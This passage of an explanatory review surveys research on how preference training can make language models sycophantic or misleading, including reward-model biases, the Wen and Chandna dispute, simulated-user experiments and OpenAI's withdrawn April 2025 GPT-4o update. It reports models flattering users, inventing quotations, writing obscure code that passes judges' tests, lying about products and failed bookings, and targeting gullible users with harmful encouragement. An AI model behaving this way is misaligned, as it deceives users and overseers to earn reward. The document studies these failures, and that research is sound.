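The reward model, the correction and the test answers are identical in every case, so every score on the test set is identical too. Knowing the true quality of each test answer wouldn't help, because the cases differ in answers that aren't in the test set. Researchers can tell the cases apart if they train a chat model on the corrected reward, or use best-of-n sampling, and then measure both quality and other features of the new answers. Even then, they can only rule out a shift to features they measured.

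Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 published works on correcting biases in preference training. None reported enough to show that a correction had removed a bias without shifting it to another feature of the answers. In five, quality fell in at least one setting, although for two the evidence came from Lamparth and colleagues' own tests. Another twelve reported better answers but did not adequately track other features. The remaining thirteen did not isolate the correction's effect on the quality of a chat model's answers. Because researchers had checked so little, the survey does not establish that gaming shifted to another feature in all 30 cases.

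Lamparth and colleagues applied the post-hoc correction to five reward models and used each to choose the best of 64 answers. Across all prompts, the average strength of the correlation between score and length fell from 0.32 to 0.04. But best-of-n sampling only compares answers to the same prompt, and among those the average strength rose slightly, from 0.10 to 0.12. The correlation was negative for the four newer reward models, so they now favoured shorter answers. The chosen answers got slightly worse for two reward models, slightly better for two and stayed about the same for one.

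### Biases in the reward models of 2026

Several of the same researchers examined these five reward models in more detail in *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026). They used school mathematics problems, where an answer can be longer and still correct, and paired a wrong answer of about 180 words with a correct one that was either concise or nearly 480 words long. An older reward model chose the correct answer far more often when it was long, while several newer ones chose it less often. The newer models' developers had selected training data to remove the preference for length, and had apparently overcorrected.

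The bias against hedging was more consistent. When a correct answer began with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think", the reward models' accuracy in choosing it over a wrong answer fell by an average of 22.6%. When both answers were wrong, all five models preferred the one without the hedge. The five included the reward model from the length-penalty experiment, which makes the proposed shift from length to confidence more plausible.

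Fein and colleagues also found biases towards answers in certain positions in a list, and weak biases for or against the writing styles of particular language models. They tried to remove each bias by finding a direction in the reward model's internal activations that separated, for example, verbose from concise answers, and then deleting that component. This substantially reduced the length and hedging biases in most cases, and often the position bias, while average accuracy on a general test fell by less than one percentage point. In best-of-64 sampling, the length correction improved the chosen answers for four of the five reward models and made them worse for the fifth.

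These are biases in reward models, and Fein and colleagues did not test how far chat models learn them during training. The biases involving style and agreement with the user were also harder to correct than the one involving length. Even on questions that the reward models could otherwise answer correctly, they favoured a wrong answer suggested by the user in 24% to 63% of cases. The researchers could not reduce this without making the reward models worse in other ways, such as being less likely to agree when the user was right.

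## Is agreeing with the user an exploit or what raters asked for?

Fein and colleagues could not remove the reward models' bias towards answers that users suggest, and chat models have a similar bias. Users are often right, so agreeing with them is often the right response. Agreement becomes sycophancy when the facts or the user's situation warrant a correction. Researchers measure sycophancy by testing models with claims known to be false or by checking whether a model changes its answer to suit the user.

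### Sycophancy without raters

Perez and colleagues (2022) ran an early test of sycophancy using multiple-choice questions about politics, philosophy and research on language processing. The user gave a short biography that revealed an opinion and asked for the model's view, and the researchers counted how often the model picked the user's answer. Wei, Huang and colleagues (2023) recount in *Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models* that sycophancy rose with model size up to 52 billion parameters, and that RLHF did not reduce it and sometimes increased it.

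Wei and colleagues put the same questions to Google's PaLM models, which had no preference training. The model with 62 billion parameters was 19.8% more sycophantic than the one with 8 billion. Instruction tuning, which trains a model on examples of instructions and good responses, raised the smaller model's sycophancy by 26%. The researchers suspect that the examples did not teach the models to distinguish a user's opinion from an instruction.

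The researchers also tested the models on obviously wrong sums, such as 1 + 1 = 956446. When the user expressed no view, all but the smallest tuned model rejected these almost every time. When the user claimed to be a professor of mathematics who agreed with the sum, the models tended to accept it. Nobody had rated these models' answers, so their sycophancy can't have been a way of exploiting raters. A short round of extra training, on claims whose truth had nothing to do with the user's opinion, made the larger models reject the false sums regardless of what the user thought.

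Training a model to predict text doesn't always make it sycophantic. On the questions about language research, OpenAI's untuned models sided with the user only slightly more than half the time, whatever their size, while some of its tuned models were clearly sycophantic. The level of sycophancy before tuning therefore varies between developers, and preference training is responsible only for the change from that level.

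### What raters' choices rewarded

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, tested five assistants in more natural conversations: Claude 1.3, Claude 2, GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 and the largest Llama 2 chat model.

| What the user does | What the assistants did |
|---|---|
| Says that they like, dislike or wrote a poem, an argument or a solution to a maths problem | Gave more positive feedback on texts the user liked or had written, and more negative feedback on texts the user disliked |
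| Challenges an answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" | Changed the answer between 32% (GPT-4) and 86% (Claude 1.3) of the time |
| Suggests a wrong answer but admits to being unsure | Lost up to 27% in accuracy (Llama 2) |
| Asks about a famous poem but names the wrong poet | Often repeated the mistake, although they could name the right poet when asked |

All five assistants had learned from human feedback, which fits the idea that raters taught them to be sycophantic but doesn't establish it. Sharma and colleagues therefore examined 15,000 comparisons from the data Anthropic had collected on helpfulness. GPT-4 compared the two answers in each pair on 23 features, such as which was more truthful, better written or closer to the user's beliefs. A statistical model then estimated how much each feature contributed to the raters' choices:

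P(A preferred to B) = σ(a₁f₁ + a₂f₂ + … + a₂₃f₂₃)

Each f is +1 if answer A has more of the feature, −1 if answer B has more, and 0 if they are equal. Each a is the weight of that feature. The formula correctly predicted 71.3% of the choices not used to fit it, about the same share as a reward model with 52 billion parameters.

Matching the user's beliefs was consistently one of the best predictors of which answer raters preferred, though not always the best. Truthfulness also counted in an answer's favour. No feature changed the probability that raters preferred an answer by more than about 6 percentage points, so between two otherwise equal answers, they would have picked the one that agreed with the user at most about 56% of the time.

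Optimizing for a reward model's score had mixed effects on sycophancy. Sharma and colleagues used the reward model behind Claude 2, which had learned from human judgments of helpfulness and AI judgments of harmlessness. When they sampled up to 32 answers from an earlier Claude model and kept the one with the highest score, the chosen answers were less likely to adopt a user's wrong answer or repeat a wrong attribution. During Claude 2's reinforcement learning, however, the model came to repeat wrong attributions more often and to tailor its feedback more often to the user's taste. Some sycophancy was already present before reinforcement learning began.

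The researchers also added a request for truthful answers to the start of each conversation before the reward model scored it. Best-of-n then consistently selected less sycophantic answers. This suggests that the reward model could identify many of the more truthful answers but normally gave truth too little weight.

### When optimization amplifies agreement

Shapira and colleagues give a precise condition for when training makes a model more sycophantic. Take one prompt in which the user expresses a false belief. Let p be the share of the starting model's answers that agree with it. Let m₁ be the average of exp(r/τ) over the agreeing answers, and m₀ the average over the correcting ones. Under the exact solution for KL-penalized training, the share of agreeing answers after training is

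p · m₁ / (p · m₁ + (1 − p) · m₀)

This is larger than p exactly when m₁ is larger than m₀, so agreement increases if agreeing answers are over-represented among the highly rewarded ones.

Suppose a model agrees with the user 30% of the time, τ is 1, and every answer that agrees scores one unit higher than every answer that corrects the user. The new share of agreeing answers is 0.3e / (0.3e + 0.7), or 54%. If agreeing answers score one unit lower instead, the share falls to 14%.

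| Share that agrees at the start | Agreement earns 1 more, τ = 1 | Agreement earns 1 less, τ = 1 | Agreement earns 1 more, τ = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 54% | 14% | 96% |
| 1% | 2.7% | 0.4% | 36% |

A model that almost never agrees with a user's false belief changes little under weak optimization, even if the reward favours agreement. The level of sycophancy after preference training therefore depends on the level before it.

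When optimization is weak, meaning τ is large, exp(r/τ) is close to 1 + r/τ. The change in the share is then approximately

p(1 − p) · (mean reward for agreeing − mean reward for correcting) / τ

So only the gap in mean reward determines the direction. With τ = 1, the approximation gives 51% and 9% for the example above, instead of the exact 54% and 14%.

Stronger optimization can reduce agreement, even when agreeing answers earn more on average, if a few corrections earn very high rewards. Suppose all agreeing answers earn 1, while 90% of corrections earn 0 and the other 10% are excellent and earn 5. The mean reward is 1 for agreement and 0.5 for corrections. Weaker optimization (τ = 10) raises agreement slightly, from 30% to 31%, but stronger optimization (τ = 1) lowers it to 7% because the excellent corrections become much more common. This effect may help to explain the mixed results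 for Claude 2.

### How raters create the gap

Only comparisons between an agreeing and a correcting answer can teach a reward model to favour one group over the other. Let P be the probability that raters prefer the agreeing answer in such a pair. If the Bradley-Terry formula describes their preferences exactly, Shapira and colleagues show that

gap in mean reward = average of log(P / (1 − P)) over these pairs

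The gap is one unit, as in the example, when raters choose the agreeing answer 73% of the time, and only 0.2 when they choose it 55% of the time. A gap of 0.2 would raise agreement from 30% to 34% with τ = 1, but to 76% with τ = 0.1.

The gap can be negative even when raters usually prefer agreement. Suppose nine in ten agreeing answers each beat a correction 60% of the time, but the tenth wins only 1% of the time. Raters then choose agreement in 54% of comparisons, yet the gap is slightly negative, because the formula gives a very low score to an answer that almost always loses.

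Shapira and colleagues suggest two reasons why raters might favour an answer that endorses a false belief. The answer may feel more supportive, even to a rater who doesn't share the belief, or the rater may share the user's mistake. If shared mistakes matter, sycophancy should be worse when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the answers. The researchers leave this as a conjecture.

They also derive the smallest correction that stops training from increasing agreement with false beliefs. It subtracts a penalty λ from the reward of each answer that agrees with one:

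λ = max(0, τ · log(m₁/m₀))

If agreement earns one more unit of reward in the example, λ is 1 and the share stays at 30%. If it earns one unit less, λ is 0 and training can still lower the share to 14%. The penalty doesn't remove sycophancy that the starting model had. It also requires developers to know which beliefs are false and to detect agreement automatically. The chat model may learn to agree in ways the detector misses, much as correcting for length can shift a bias elsewhere.

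### How often the reward favours agreement

To measure the gap, Shapira and colleagues used factual questions from Sharma and colleagues' tests in which the user suggested an answer or challenged the model's. For each prompt, they generated 64 answers with an instruction to support the user and 64 with an instruction to be accurate. Three public reward models, with 0.4 billion to 7 billion parameters, then scored the answers.

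On roughly 30–40% of prompts, the agreeing answers had the higher average score. As n grew, best-of-n sampling made sycophantic answers more common on those prompts and less common on the rest. Across all the prompts, a model was also more sycophantic after reinforcement learning than before.

The size of the gap is less certain than its effect. The two groups of answers came from different instructions, and the researchers did not control for differences in length or tone. Agreeing answers may have scored well partly because they sounded more confident, since reward models tend to give confident answers higher scores. The reward models were also smaller than those that large developers use.

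Even taken at face value, the figures partly support both views. The reward favoured users' mistakes often enough for optimization to produce a lot of sycophancy, but it favoured the correction on most prompts. If raters had simply wanted flattery, we would expect the reward to favour the mistakes on most prompts.

### Gaming the objective or meeting it

Shapira and colleagues call sycophancy "a feature of the preference distribution" rather than a result of how reward models learn. If they are right, the reward model correctly learned what raters liked and the chat model correctly learned to provide it, so it is unclear whether sycophancy counts as gaming.

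Under Krakovna and colleagues' broad definition, sycophancy is still gaming if the developers wanted accuracy. OpenAI wanted InstructGPT to be truthful, so flattering an annotator with a falsehood would count as gaming even if the annotator preferred that answer.

The opposite answer is that a model that agrees with the user has met its objective. A developer who trains a model on which answers people prefer has made those preferences the goal. On this view, the fault lies in what the developer asked for, and calling the agreement an exploit wrongly blames the model's search for reward.

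Whichever answer one prefers, the relocation view also makes the factual claim that models took advantage of their judges' mistakes. Whether that is true depends on why raters chose agreeable responses. If they were mistaken, more time and better information should reduce sycophancy, while more persuasive models should make it worse. If they really preferred agreement, better information would change little.

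A direct test would be to find cases where raters chose an answer that endorsed a false claim, tell those raters the facts and ask them to choose again. Some people change their minds anyway, so a control group should judge the same pairs again without being told the facts. If 10% of the control group and 60% of the informed group switched, about half of the original choices were probably mistakes. The control group would also be useful if some choices don't reflect a stable judgment at all. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) hypothesize in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* that stress during annotation may shift what people prefer, but they have no data yet.

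### Raters who can't check the facts

Sharma and colleagues ran an experiment fairly close to this test. They collected 266 common misconceptions and ranked them in eight levels of difficulty, based on the probability Claude 2 assigned to each being true. For each misconception, they prepared one answer that convincingly agreed with it and one that corrected it and explained why it was wrong. They used a reward model to choose the agreeing answer as the best of 4,096 attempts. Five crowdworkers without internet access then judged each pair.

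The crowdworkers tended to prefer the correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. A general taste for agreement doesn't easily explain this, because every pair contained an agreeing answer. The crowdworkers were also judging answers to somebody else's misconception, so they had less reason to want flattery. The pattern looks more like people failing to spot a falsehood, which supports the relocation view. However, the researchers made the false answers as persuasive as they could, so the experiment doesn't show how often ordinary raters faced such a choice.

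The Claude 2 reward model behaved similarly. It preferred the agreeing answer to a bare correction 95% of the time. When the correction came with an explanation, the model usually preferred the correction, but for the hardest misconceptions it still chose the agreeing answer 45% of the time. Some of the apparent preference for agreement may therefore come from a preference for explanations.

### Agreement in real preference data

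The strongest challenge to the idea that raters want flattery is *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026), in which researchers at Meta re-examined three sets of human comparisons. HH-RLHF is the Anthropic data that Sharma and colleagues had used, Chatbot Arena contains votes by ordinary users, and Community Alignment contains judgments by annotators in five countries. A language model classified each user claim as, for example, valid, contested or invalid, and scored how far each answer agreed with it. On 299 other examples, this grader matched the majority of three human judges 92% of the time.

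| | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred answer was more agreeable | 35.5% | 28.4% | 15.8% |
| Both were equally agreeable | 39.6% | 51.8% | 69.8% |
| Preferred answer was less agreeable | 24.9% | 19.8% | 14.3% |
| Gap (more minus less) | +10.6% | +8.6% | +1.5% |
| Gap for valid factual claims | +14.5% | +14.2% | +4.1% |
| Gap for invalid moral or interpersonal claims | +3.4% | +23.4% | −2.3% |

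The overall preference for agreement was weak and often strongest when the user was right. Preferring an answer that confirms a true claim is good judgment, but Sharma and colleagues' estimate of the preference for answers that match the user's beliefs did not separate this from sycophancy.

The last row shows that the answer depends on who is judging. Chatbot Arena's voters clearly favoured agreement with invalid moral or interpersonal claims, while Community Alignment's annotators slightly favoured disagreement. This fits Shapira and colleagues' conjecture that people are more lenient towards beliefs in their own prompts, since Arena voters judge answers to their own questions. But the datasets also differ in their instructions, topics and models, so the comparison can't isolate the cause.

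A weak preference in the data can still have a large effect. The more agreeable answer won 55.3% of comparisons in HH-RLHF, counting ties as half. The preference for longer answers in the WebGPT data was about as small, at 55.7%, but it dominated the reward model and made the chat model's answers considerably longer. Bhattacharjee and colleagues did not train any models on the human comparisons, so they can't say whether training would increase agreement in the same way.

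If a dataset contains many valid claims, raters may reward agreement for good reasons, but the reward model may still learn that agreement is good in general. It would then also favor agreement with false claims, where raters might have preferred a correction. This sycophancy would come from the reward model's error in predicting human judgment, not from human error or a real preference. That would contradict Shapira and colleagues' description of sycophancy as a feature of the preferences. Developers could reduce this kind of sycophancy by collecting more comparisons about false claims.

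An experiment with AI judges gives a clearer case of a model learning what its judges were instructed to reward. Bhattacharjee and colleagues selected 20 values, such as empathy and supportiveness, that were likely to make judges favour sycophancy, and had a language model write grading instructions for them. The instructions for supportiveness rewarded answers that "validate" the user's views. A small Llama model trained with these judges agreed inappropriately in 39.9% of test cases, compared with 36.9% when the instructions favoured the opposite of each value. The judges had not been misled, since they were following their instructions, and the effect was modest even though the researchers had chosen the values most likely to produce it.

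Some sycophancy also depends on the information a model has about the user. Placing a one-paragraph profile of the user before the question increased inappropriate agreement in all 14 models tested, by an average of 7 percentage points, with no further training. Without a profile, the rates ranged from 0.18% to 47.9%. This range among models from large developers suggests that training assistants for people to use doesn't have to make them sycophantic.

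### When there is no fact to check

When a rater judges personal advice, there may be no clear fact to get wrong. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) compared 11 models with people who gave advice online. One test used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum whose readers had judged each of these posters to be in the wrong. On average, the models said the poster was not at fault in 51% of these cases.

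The researchers then studied how people respond to such advice. In one experiment, 804 participants imagined themselves in a conflict and read an answer that either took their side or told them they were wrong. In another, 800 participants discussed a conflict from their own lives with a version of GPT-4o that either supported or criticized them.

| Effect of the supportive AI, compared with the critical one | Imagined conflict | Own conflict |
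|---|---|---|
| Rated quality of the answers | +9% | +9% |
| Willingness to use the AI again | +13% | +13% |
| Belief that they were in the right | +62% | +25% |
| Willingness to apologize or make amends | −28% | −10% |

In the final version, which *Science* published in March 2026, Cheng and colleagues report three experiments with 2,405 participants in total.

A company might train on these people's ratings, and they rated the supportive answers higher. This looks like a learned preference, but there are two reasons to be cautious. First, the critical AI in the live conversations had instructions to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". Some participants may have disliked its harshness but would have been happy with a tactful, balanced answer. Second, participants described the supportive AI as objective and fair about as often as the critical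 one. If they thought they were getting an impartial opinion, they were wrong about what they were rating, even if they enjoyed it.

For these participants, the relevant facts are how the AI arrived at its opinion and how such advice affects people's willingness to make amends. Cheng and colleagues think preferences may shift once people can see the sycophancy. Their participants learned that the AI's stance was part of the experiment only after giving their ratings.

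## Do models learn to mislead the people who judge them?

Sycophancy only works on people who already have an opinion, but preference training might also teach a model to make wrong answers convincing to anyone who judges them. That would seriously weaken the suppression view. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this with human judges and concluded that it happens. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) found serious faults in that study's training set-up, and accuracy rose sharply when they repaired one part of the experiment.

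### The experiment with human judges

Wen and colleagues used two tasks with known right answers. In the reading task, from the QuALITY dataset, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In the programming task, from the APPS dataset, a program counted as correct only if it passed all its tests, an average of 34.

The starting models had 7 billion parameters and had learned the tasks by imitation. The researchers then trained them by reinforcement learning with three different rewards:

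- **Reading, general:** a reward model trained on votes from Chatbot Arena.
- **Reading, task-specific:** a reward model trained on people's evaluations of arguments about such passages.
- **Programming:** a fixed rule that rewarded a program for passing the two easiest tests. In a pilot study, people had checked programs with only 2.4 simple tests on average, and the researchers wanted to imitate them.

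Next, 35 experienced readers and 10 students who knew the programming language judged answers from before and after training, without knowing which were which. The readers had three minutes and could see the passage, while the students had ten minutes and could run the program on their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct judgments.

| | Reading, general reward | Reading, task-specific reward | Programming |
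|---|---|---|---|
| Change in true accuracy, in points | −1.8 | Little change | Little change |
| Change in human approval, in points | +9.4 | +6.0 | +14.3 |
| How often the judges were wrong | 40.8% → 48.2% | 42.9% → 58.5% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| How often they approved a wrong answer | 46.7% → 70.2% | 41.0% → 65.1% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The last row covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so the increase can't come from a change in which questions it failed. The judges hadn't become careless either. Readers used their full three minutes for both versions of the model, and the students spent slightly longer on programs from the trained one.

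Even before the model's training, the readers were wrong more than 40% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, and someone reading 250 words a minute would finish about a fifth of that in three minutes.

### What the persuasive answers looked like

One question was why a doctor could examine an alien character called Parks without becoming suspicious. The right answer was that Parks's species has almost the same anatomy as humans. Both versions of the model answered that his disguise was too good, and both invented a quotation to support this. The starting model's quotation was garbled, and the judge rejected it. In the trained model's quotation, the doctor pats Parks on the back and calls him a fine specimen of a healthy human being, and the judge accepted this as direct evidence.

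In other cases, the starting model gave itself away by arguing for both answers, while the trained model argued consistently for the wrong one.

The trained programming model's incorrect code was harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more complicated control flow. In one example, the starting model put its main check in a short function where a judge could easily see the mistake. The trained model used nested loops instead. Its program passed every test the judge wrote but only 26.8% of the dataset's tests for that problem, compared with 58.3% for the starting model's program.

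As a control, Wen and colleagues also trained models with a reward for true correctness. Accuracy then rose on both tasks, and people's approval of wrong answers increased much less. So the large effect depended on what the reward measured, not on reinforcement learning alone.

The programming result is hard to place in the dispute about human judgment because, although people judged the finished programs, a fixed rule supplied the reward during training. That makes the set-up closer to outcome-based reinforcement learning with poor tests. But the rule agreed with the judges almost as well as they agreed with each other (a correlation of 0.59, compared with 0.63), so it is a reasonable stand-in for a person judging in a hurry.

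### What the reward model and the chat model couldn't see

Chandna and colleagues had planned to build on this work. When they reran the reading task with the general reward model, the reward rose while accuracy fell slightly, as in the original experiment. But they noticed that their trained models chose the same letter about 98% of the time. The starting model published with the original code already answered "B" in 88.5% of cases. They looked for the cause in the code and found two problems.

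The reward model received the question, the two answers and the model's argument, but not the story, so it could not check whether a quotation was real. The task-specific reward model was also trained on examples that did not include the story.

The code cut each story off after about 480 tokens, roughly a tenth of an average passage, so the chat model saw only the beginning. Chandna and colleagues gave GPT-4o the full and shortened versions and asked whether the shortened one still contained enough information to settle the question. GPT-4o answered no for about 86–88% of the questions. It is a fairly reliable judge of this, since it answered 92–95% of the questions correctly from the full text.

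In most cases, then, the chat model could only guess the answer, and the reward model could only score how plausible the argument sounded. Training could improve the arguments a lot but accuracy only a little. Wen and colleagues describe their set-up as a standard RLHF pipeline, and their paper doesn't mention the shortened stories.

### The repaired experiment

Chandna and colleagues gave the full story to both the chat model and the reward model. To handle the longer text, they replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1. They also had the model reason before choosing an answer, and rewrote the reward model's instructions to focus on whether the answer was correct.

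As the reward rose, accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. (A training curve in the appendix shows it rising from 36% to 70%.) The gaming had stopped, in the sense that a higher reward no longer came with lower accuracy.

They then cut the story again but kept the new model and instructions. Accuracy stayed near chance, so access to the story explains most of the improvement. But accuracy didn't fall as the reward rose, so the gaming did not return. The newer model or the new instructions must have prevented the original decline, but the researchers did not test them separately.

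This last result is weaker evidence against gaming than it sounds. With two possible answers, a model that always picks the same letter is right about half the time, so accuracy that is already near chance can't fall much. In the original experiment, accuracy fell by only 1.8 points. More importantly, people there approved wrong answers more often, which can happen without any change in accuracy.

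The repaired experiment can't show whether that still happens, because Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human study. They also didn't rerun the task-specific reward model or the programming task. Each run with full stories took about three days on eight high-end processors, and they had a small academic budget.

A rough calculation shows why the human study matters and why the repair would be valuable whatever the study found. In the original reading task with the general reward model, about 22% of all answers were both wrong and approved before training, and about 35% were afterwards. The repaired model was wrong 28% of the time. If people approved 70% of its wrong answers, as in the original experiment, about 20% of all its answers would be both wrong and approved. The figure would be lower than 35% because the repaired model makes far fewer mistakes, even if they are just as persuasive.

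The programming task had less serious faults. The experiment's code cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense, unreadable programs. Chandna and colleagues say they would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the effect. The programming result is therefore more reliable than the reading result, although it is weaker evidence about learned human preferences.

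### The original authors' reply

Wen and colleagues replied that they had deliberately given the reward model limited information. People with limited time can't check a long source for every answer, they argued, so a judge without the story is a realistic stand-in. They added that common training software shortens long texts, and that many companies can't afford to train on full ones, even if the largest developers can. They still consider the effect on human judges unintended because they neither instructed the model to deceive anyone nor rewarded it for deception.

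The point about judges is a good one. The readers had the story and were still fooled, because three minutes was too short to check it. However, the reward model could not look up any quotations, while even a hurried reader can look up some. Wen and colleagues based this choice on earlier research, but Chandna and colleagues add that the judges in that research had other help, such as a tool that marked which quotations were genuine.

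The reply is less convincing about the chat model. Hiding most of the story from the model that answers removes the honest way to get a higher reward. This does not imitate a hurried judge, and a developer who noticed it would normally fix it. The experiment is good evidence that training can make guesses more persuasive, but poor evidence that a model with the facts would learn to argue against them.

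### When the model has the facts and the judge doesn't

*RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested this missing case. A chatbot advised customers choosing between three products. Only the chatbot had a table of the products' features. A larger language model played the customers and compared the chatbot's answers, and the researchers trained the chatbot on these comparisons.

They measured the true value of each purchase. Buying nothing scored 0, and buying a product without the feature the customer needed scored −1. The score for a suitable product was the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price paid, so paying $500 when a $400 product was suitable scored 0.8.

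When the simulated customers judged the advice immediately, their satisfaction rose during training, but the true value of their purchases fell below zero. In one example, the trained chatbot told a customer that two televisions had 8K resolution when none did. The researchers then had the simulated customers judge the advice after learning whether the product met their needs. With this change, satisfaction and true value rose together, and the chatbot said that no television had 8K resolution.

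*Machine Bullshit*, a second 2025 paper by Liang, Hu and colleagues, examines how often such a chatbot made false or unsupported claims. The researchers varied the chatbot's information about whether the cheapest product had the feature the customer wanted.

| What the chatbot's information showed | Claimed the feature was there, before training | After training on immediate satisfaction |
|---|---|---|
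| The product has it | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Nothing either way | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| The product lacks it | 11.8% | 67.9% |

The researchers also estimated the model's beliefs from the probabilities it gave to multiple-choice answers. They concluded that it had not become much more confused about the facts, but its claims no longer closely matched its beliefs. This is stronger evidence of misleading behaviour than the reading task, where the model mostly lacked the facts. But the feedback in training came from language models rather than people, and the shop was designed so that an honest answer often disappointed the customer.

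| Experiment | Did the chat model have the facts? | Could the judge in training check them? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original reading task | Mostly not | No | Accuracy fell slightly and people approved more wrong answers |
| Reading task with cuts restored | Mostly not | No | Accuracy stayed near chance |
| Repaired reading task | Yes | Yes | Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% |
| Shop, immediate judgment | Yes | No | Satisfaction rose and purchases got worse |
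| Shop, judgment after the outcome | Yes | Yes, by seeing the outcome | Satisfaction rose and purchases improved |

### When persuasion pays

A simple made-up model shows why the judge's information matters so much. Suppose a judge properly checks a share c of the answers and otherwise goes by how convincing an answer sounds, s, on a scale from 0 to 1. The average reward for an answer is then

c · q + (1 − c) · s

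where q is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong.

For example, the honest answer "none of these has 8K" might have s = 0.6, and a false claim that one does might have s = 0.9. If the judge never checks, the false claim scores higher, 0.9 to 0.6. If the judge checks half the answers, the honest one scores higher on average, 0.8 to 0.45. The average scores are equal when the judge checks about 23% of answers. So a judge can reward accuracy without catching every falsehood, but sounding more convincing still raises an answer's average score unless the judge checks everything. A chat model that doesn't have the facts can reliably improve only s.

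### Which case did ordinary chat training resemble?

Ordinary chat training probably included both. Developers would normally give the chat model and the reward model the whole prompt, as in the repaired experiment. If someone asks for a summary of a short text or a rewritten email, the judge has everything it needs to assess the answer. Accurate answers should score higher on such prompts, and the suppression view is most plausible there.

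Other prompts are more like the shop or the original reading task. An annotator may not have time to test a program, read a long report or look up a citation, and the reward model can't look anything up. A pleasant falsehood may then score higher than a disappointing truth, even if the chat model could have answered correctly. If it couldn't, an invented citation may score higher than "I don't know."

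The share of each kind of prompt is unknown and would have varied between developers. Some developers paid experts or gave annotators more time, while Wen and colleagues note that crowdsourced ratings often come from untrained, anonymous people who spend about a minute on each rating. The experiments support the relocation view's claim that training can reward persuasion over accuracy, but they don't show that it usually did so in released chat models.

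Chandna and colleagues accept that optimizing for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people, and that this has happened in real products trained on user feedback. They question how far it happens with annotators, who can at least be given instructions, sources and time to check.

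## What the withdrawn GPT-4o update of April 2025 shows

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, ChatGPT's default model at the time, because it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI had trained the update with an additional reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Five months earlier, *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) had reported much more harmful results from training models on simulated ratings of this kind.

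### Training on simulated users

Williams and colleagues started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small chat model from Meta that already had safety training. Other language models played the users and rated its answers. In each round, the researchers collected conversations, marked the best-rated as thumbs-up and the worst-rated as thumbs-down, and trained the chat model on these labels. The updated model produced the conversations for the next round. The training algorithm, Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, can learn from individual ratings and doesn't need comparisons between answers.

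| Setting | Opening prompts | Length in turns | What the model learned to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Therapy-like talk | 76,800 | 1 | Encourage drug use, violence or theft if the user wanted encouragement |
| Help with bookings | 12,800 | 2 | Claim that a failed booking had worked, or talk the user out of booking |
| Advice on a risky action | 25,600 | 2 | Leave out the risks, so that more users went ahead |
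| Political questions | 12,800 | 1 | Agree strongly with the user, however extreme the view |

The model learned these behaviours within a few rounds, although most of them went against its safety training. The conversations lasted at most two turns, so keeping them short gave little protection. In exploratory runs with up to ten turns, the harm didn't increase much further, but the researchers attributed this to unstable training.

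In these first runs, every simulated user rewarded the harmful answers. The researchers then divided the therapy users into a "gameable" group, who would reward harmful encouragement, and a larger group who would not. The profiles contained hints that the gameable users were gullible or depended on the chatbot, and that the others made their own decisions. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in that group while giving everyone else appropriate advice. The result also held when the profiles didn't mention gullibility.

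A made-up example shows why such a small minority is enough. Suppose 2% of users are gameable, and a harmful answer earns one point more than a good one from them and one point less from everyone else. If the model can't tell users apart, the harmful answer is on average 0.98 − 0.02 = 0.96 points worse, and training discourages it. If the prompt reveals that a user is gameable, the harmful answer is one point better on that prompt, however rare such prompts are. The exact solution for KL-penalized training applies to each prompt separately, so the minority's size affects how quickly a model learns to target it, but not the behavior it would theoretically end up with.

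Annotator feedback differs in this respect. Williams and colleagues point out that a model usually knows nothing about the annotator who will judge its answer, so it can only learn tricks that work on annotators in general.

Standard tests mostly missed the problem. Scores on two sycophancy tests and a toxicity test often didn't change after training, and with 2% gameable users they were no different from the starting model's. Mixing in safety data, up to 75% of the total, did little to reduce the harm in the therapy setting but improved the test scores. The researchers also had GPT-4o mini remove harmful conversations from the training data. In the booking setting, the trained model then stopped lying about failed bookings but learned to discourage people from booking, for example by mentioning bad weather at their destination.

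The experiment had no real users, and the researchers concede that some of the simulated feedback was unrealistic. They argue that their results still matter if even a small fraction of real users would reward harmful answers. They also got similar results with Google's Gemma 2 models of up to 27 billion parameters. This is good evidence that models can learn to find and exploit gameable feedback during training, but it doesn't show how much of that feedback a real chat product receives.

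### The update and its withdrawal

OpenAI began rolling out the GPT-4o update on Thursday, 24 April 2025, and finished the next day. Staff monitored early use over the weekend and by Sunday saw that something was wrong. Late that night, they changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation, to reduce the problem quickly. On Monday, 28 April, they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

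According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the fuller of its two accounts, the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. The New York Times investigation *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) describes a milder case, in which ChatGPT told a user who jokingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe" that the idea had potential.

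### How a change in the rewards could tip the balance

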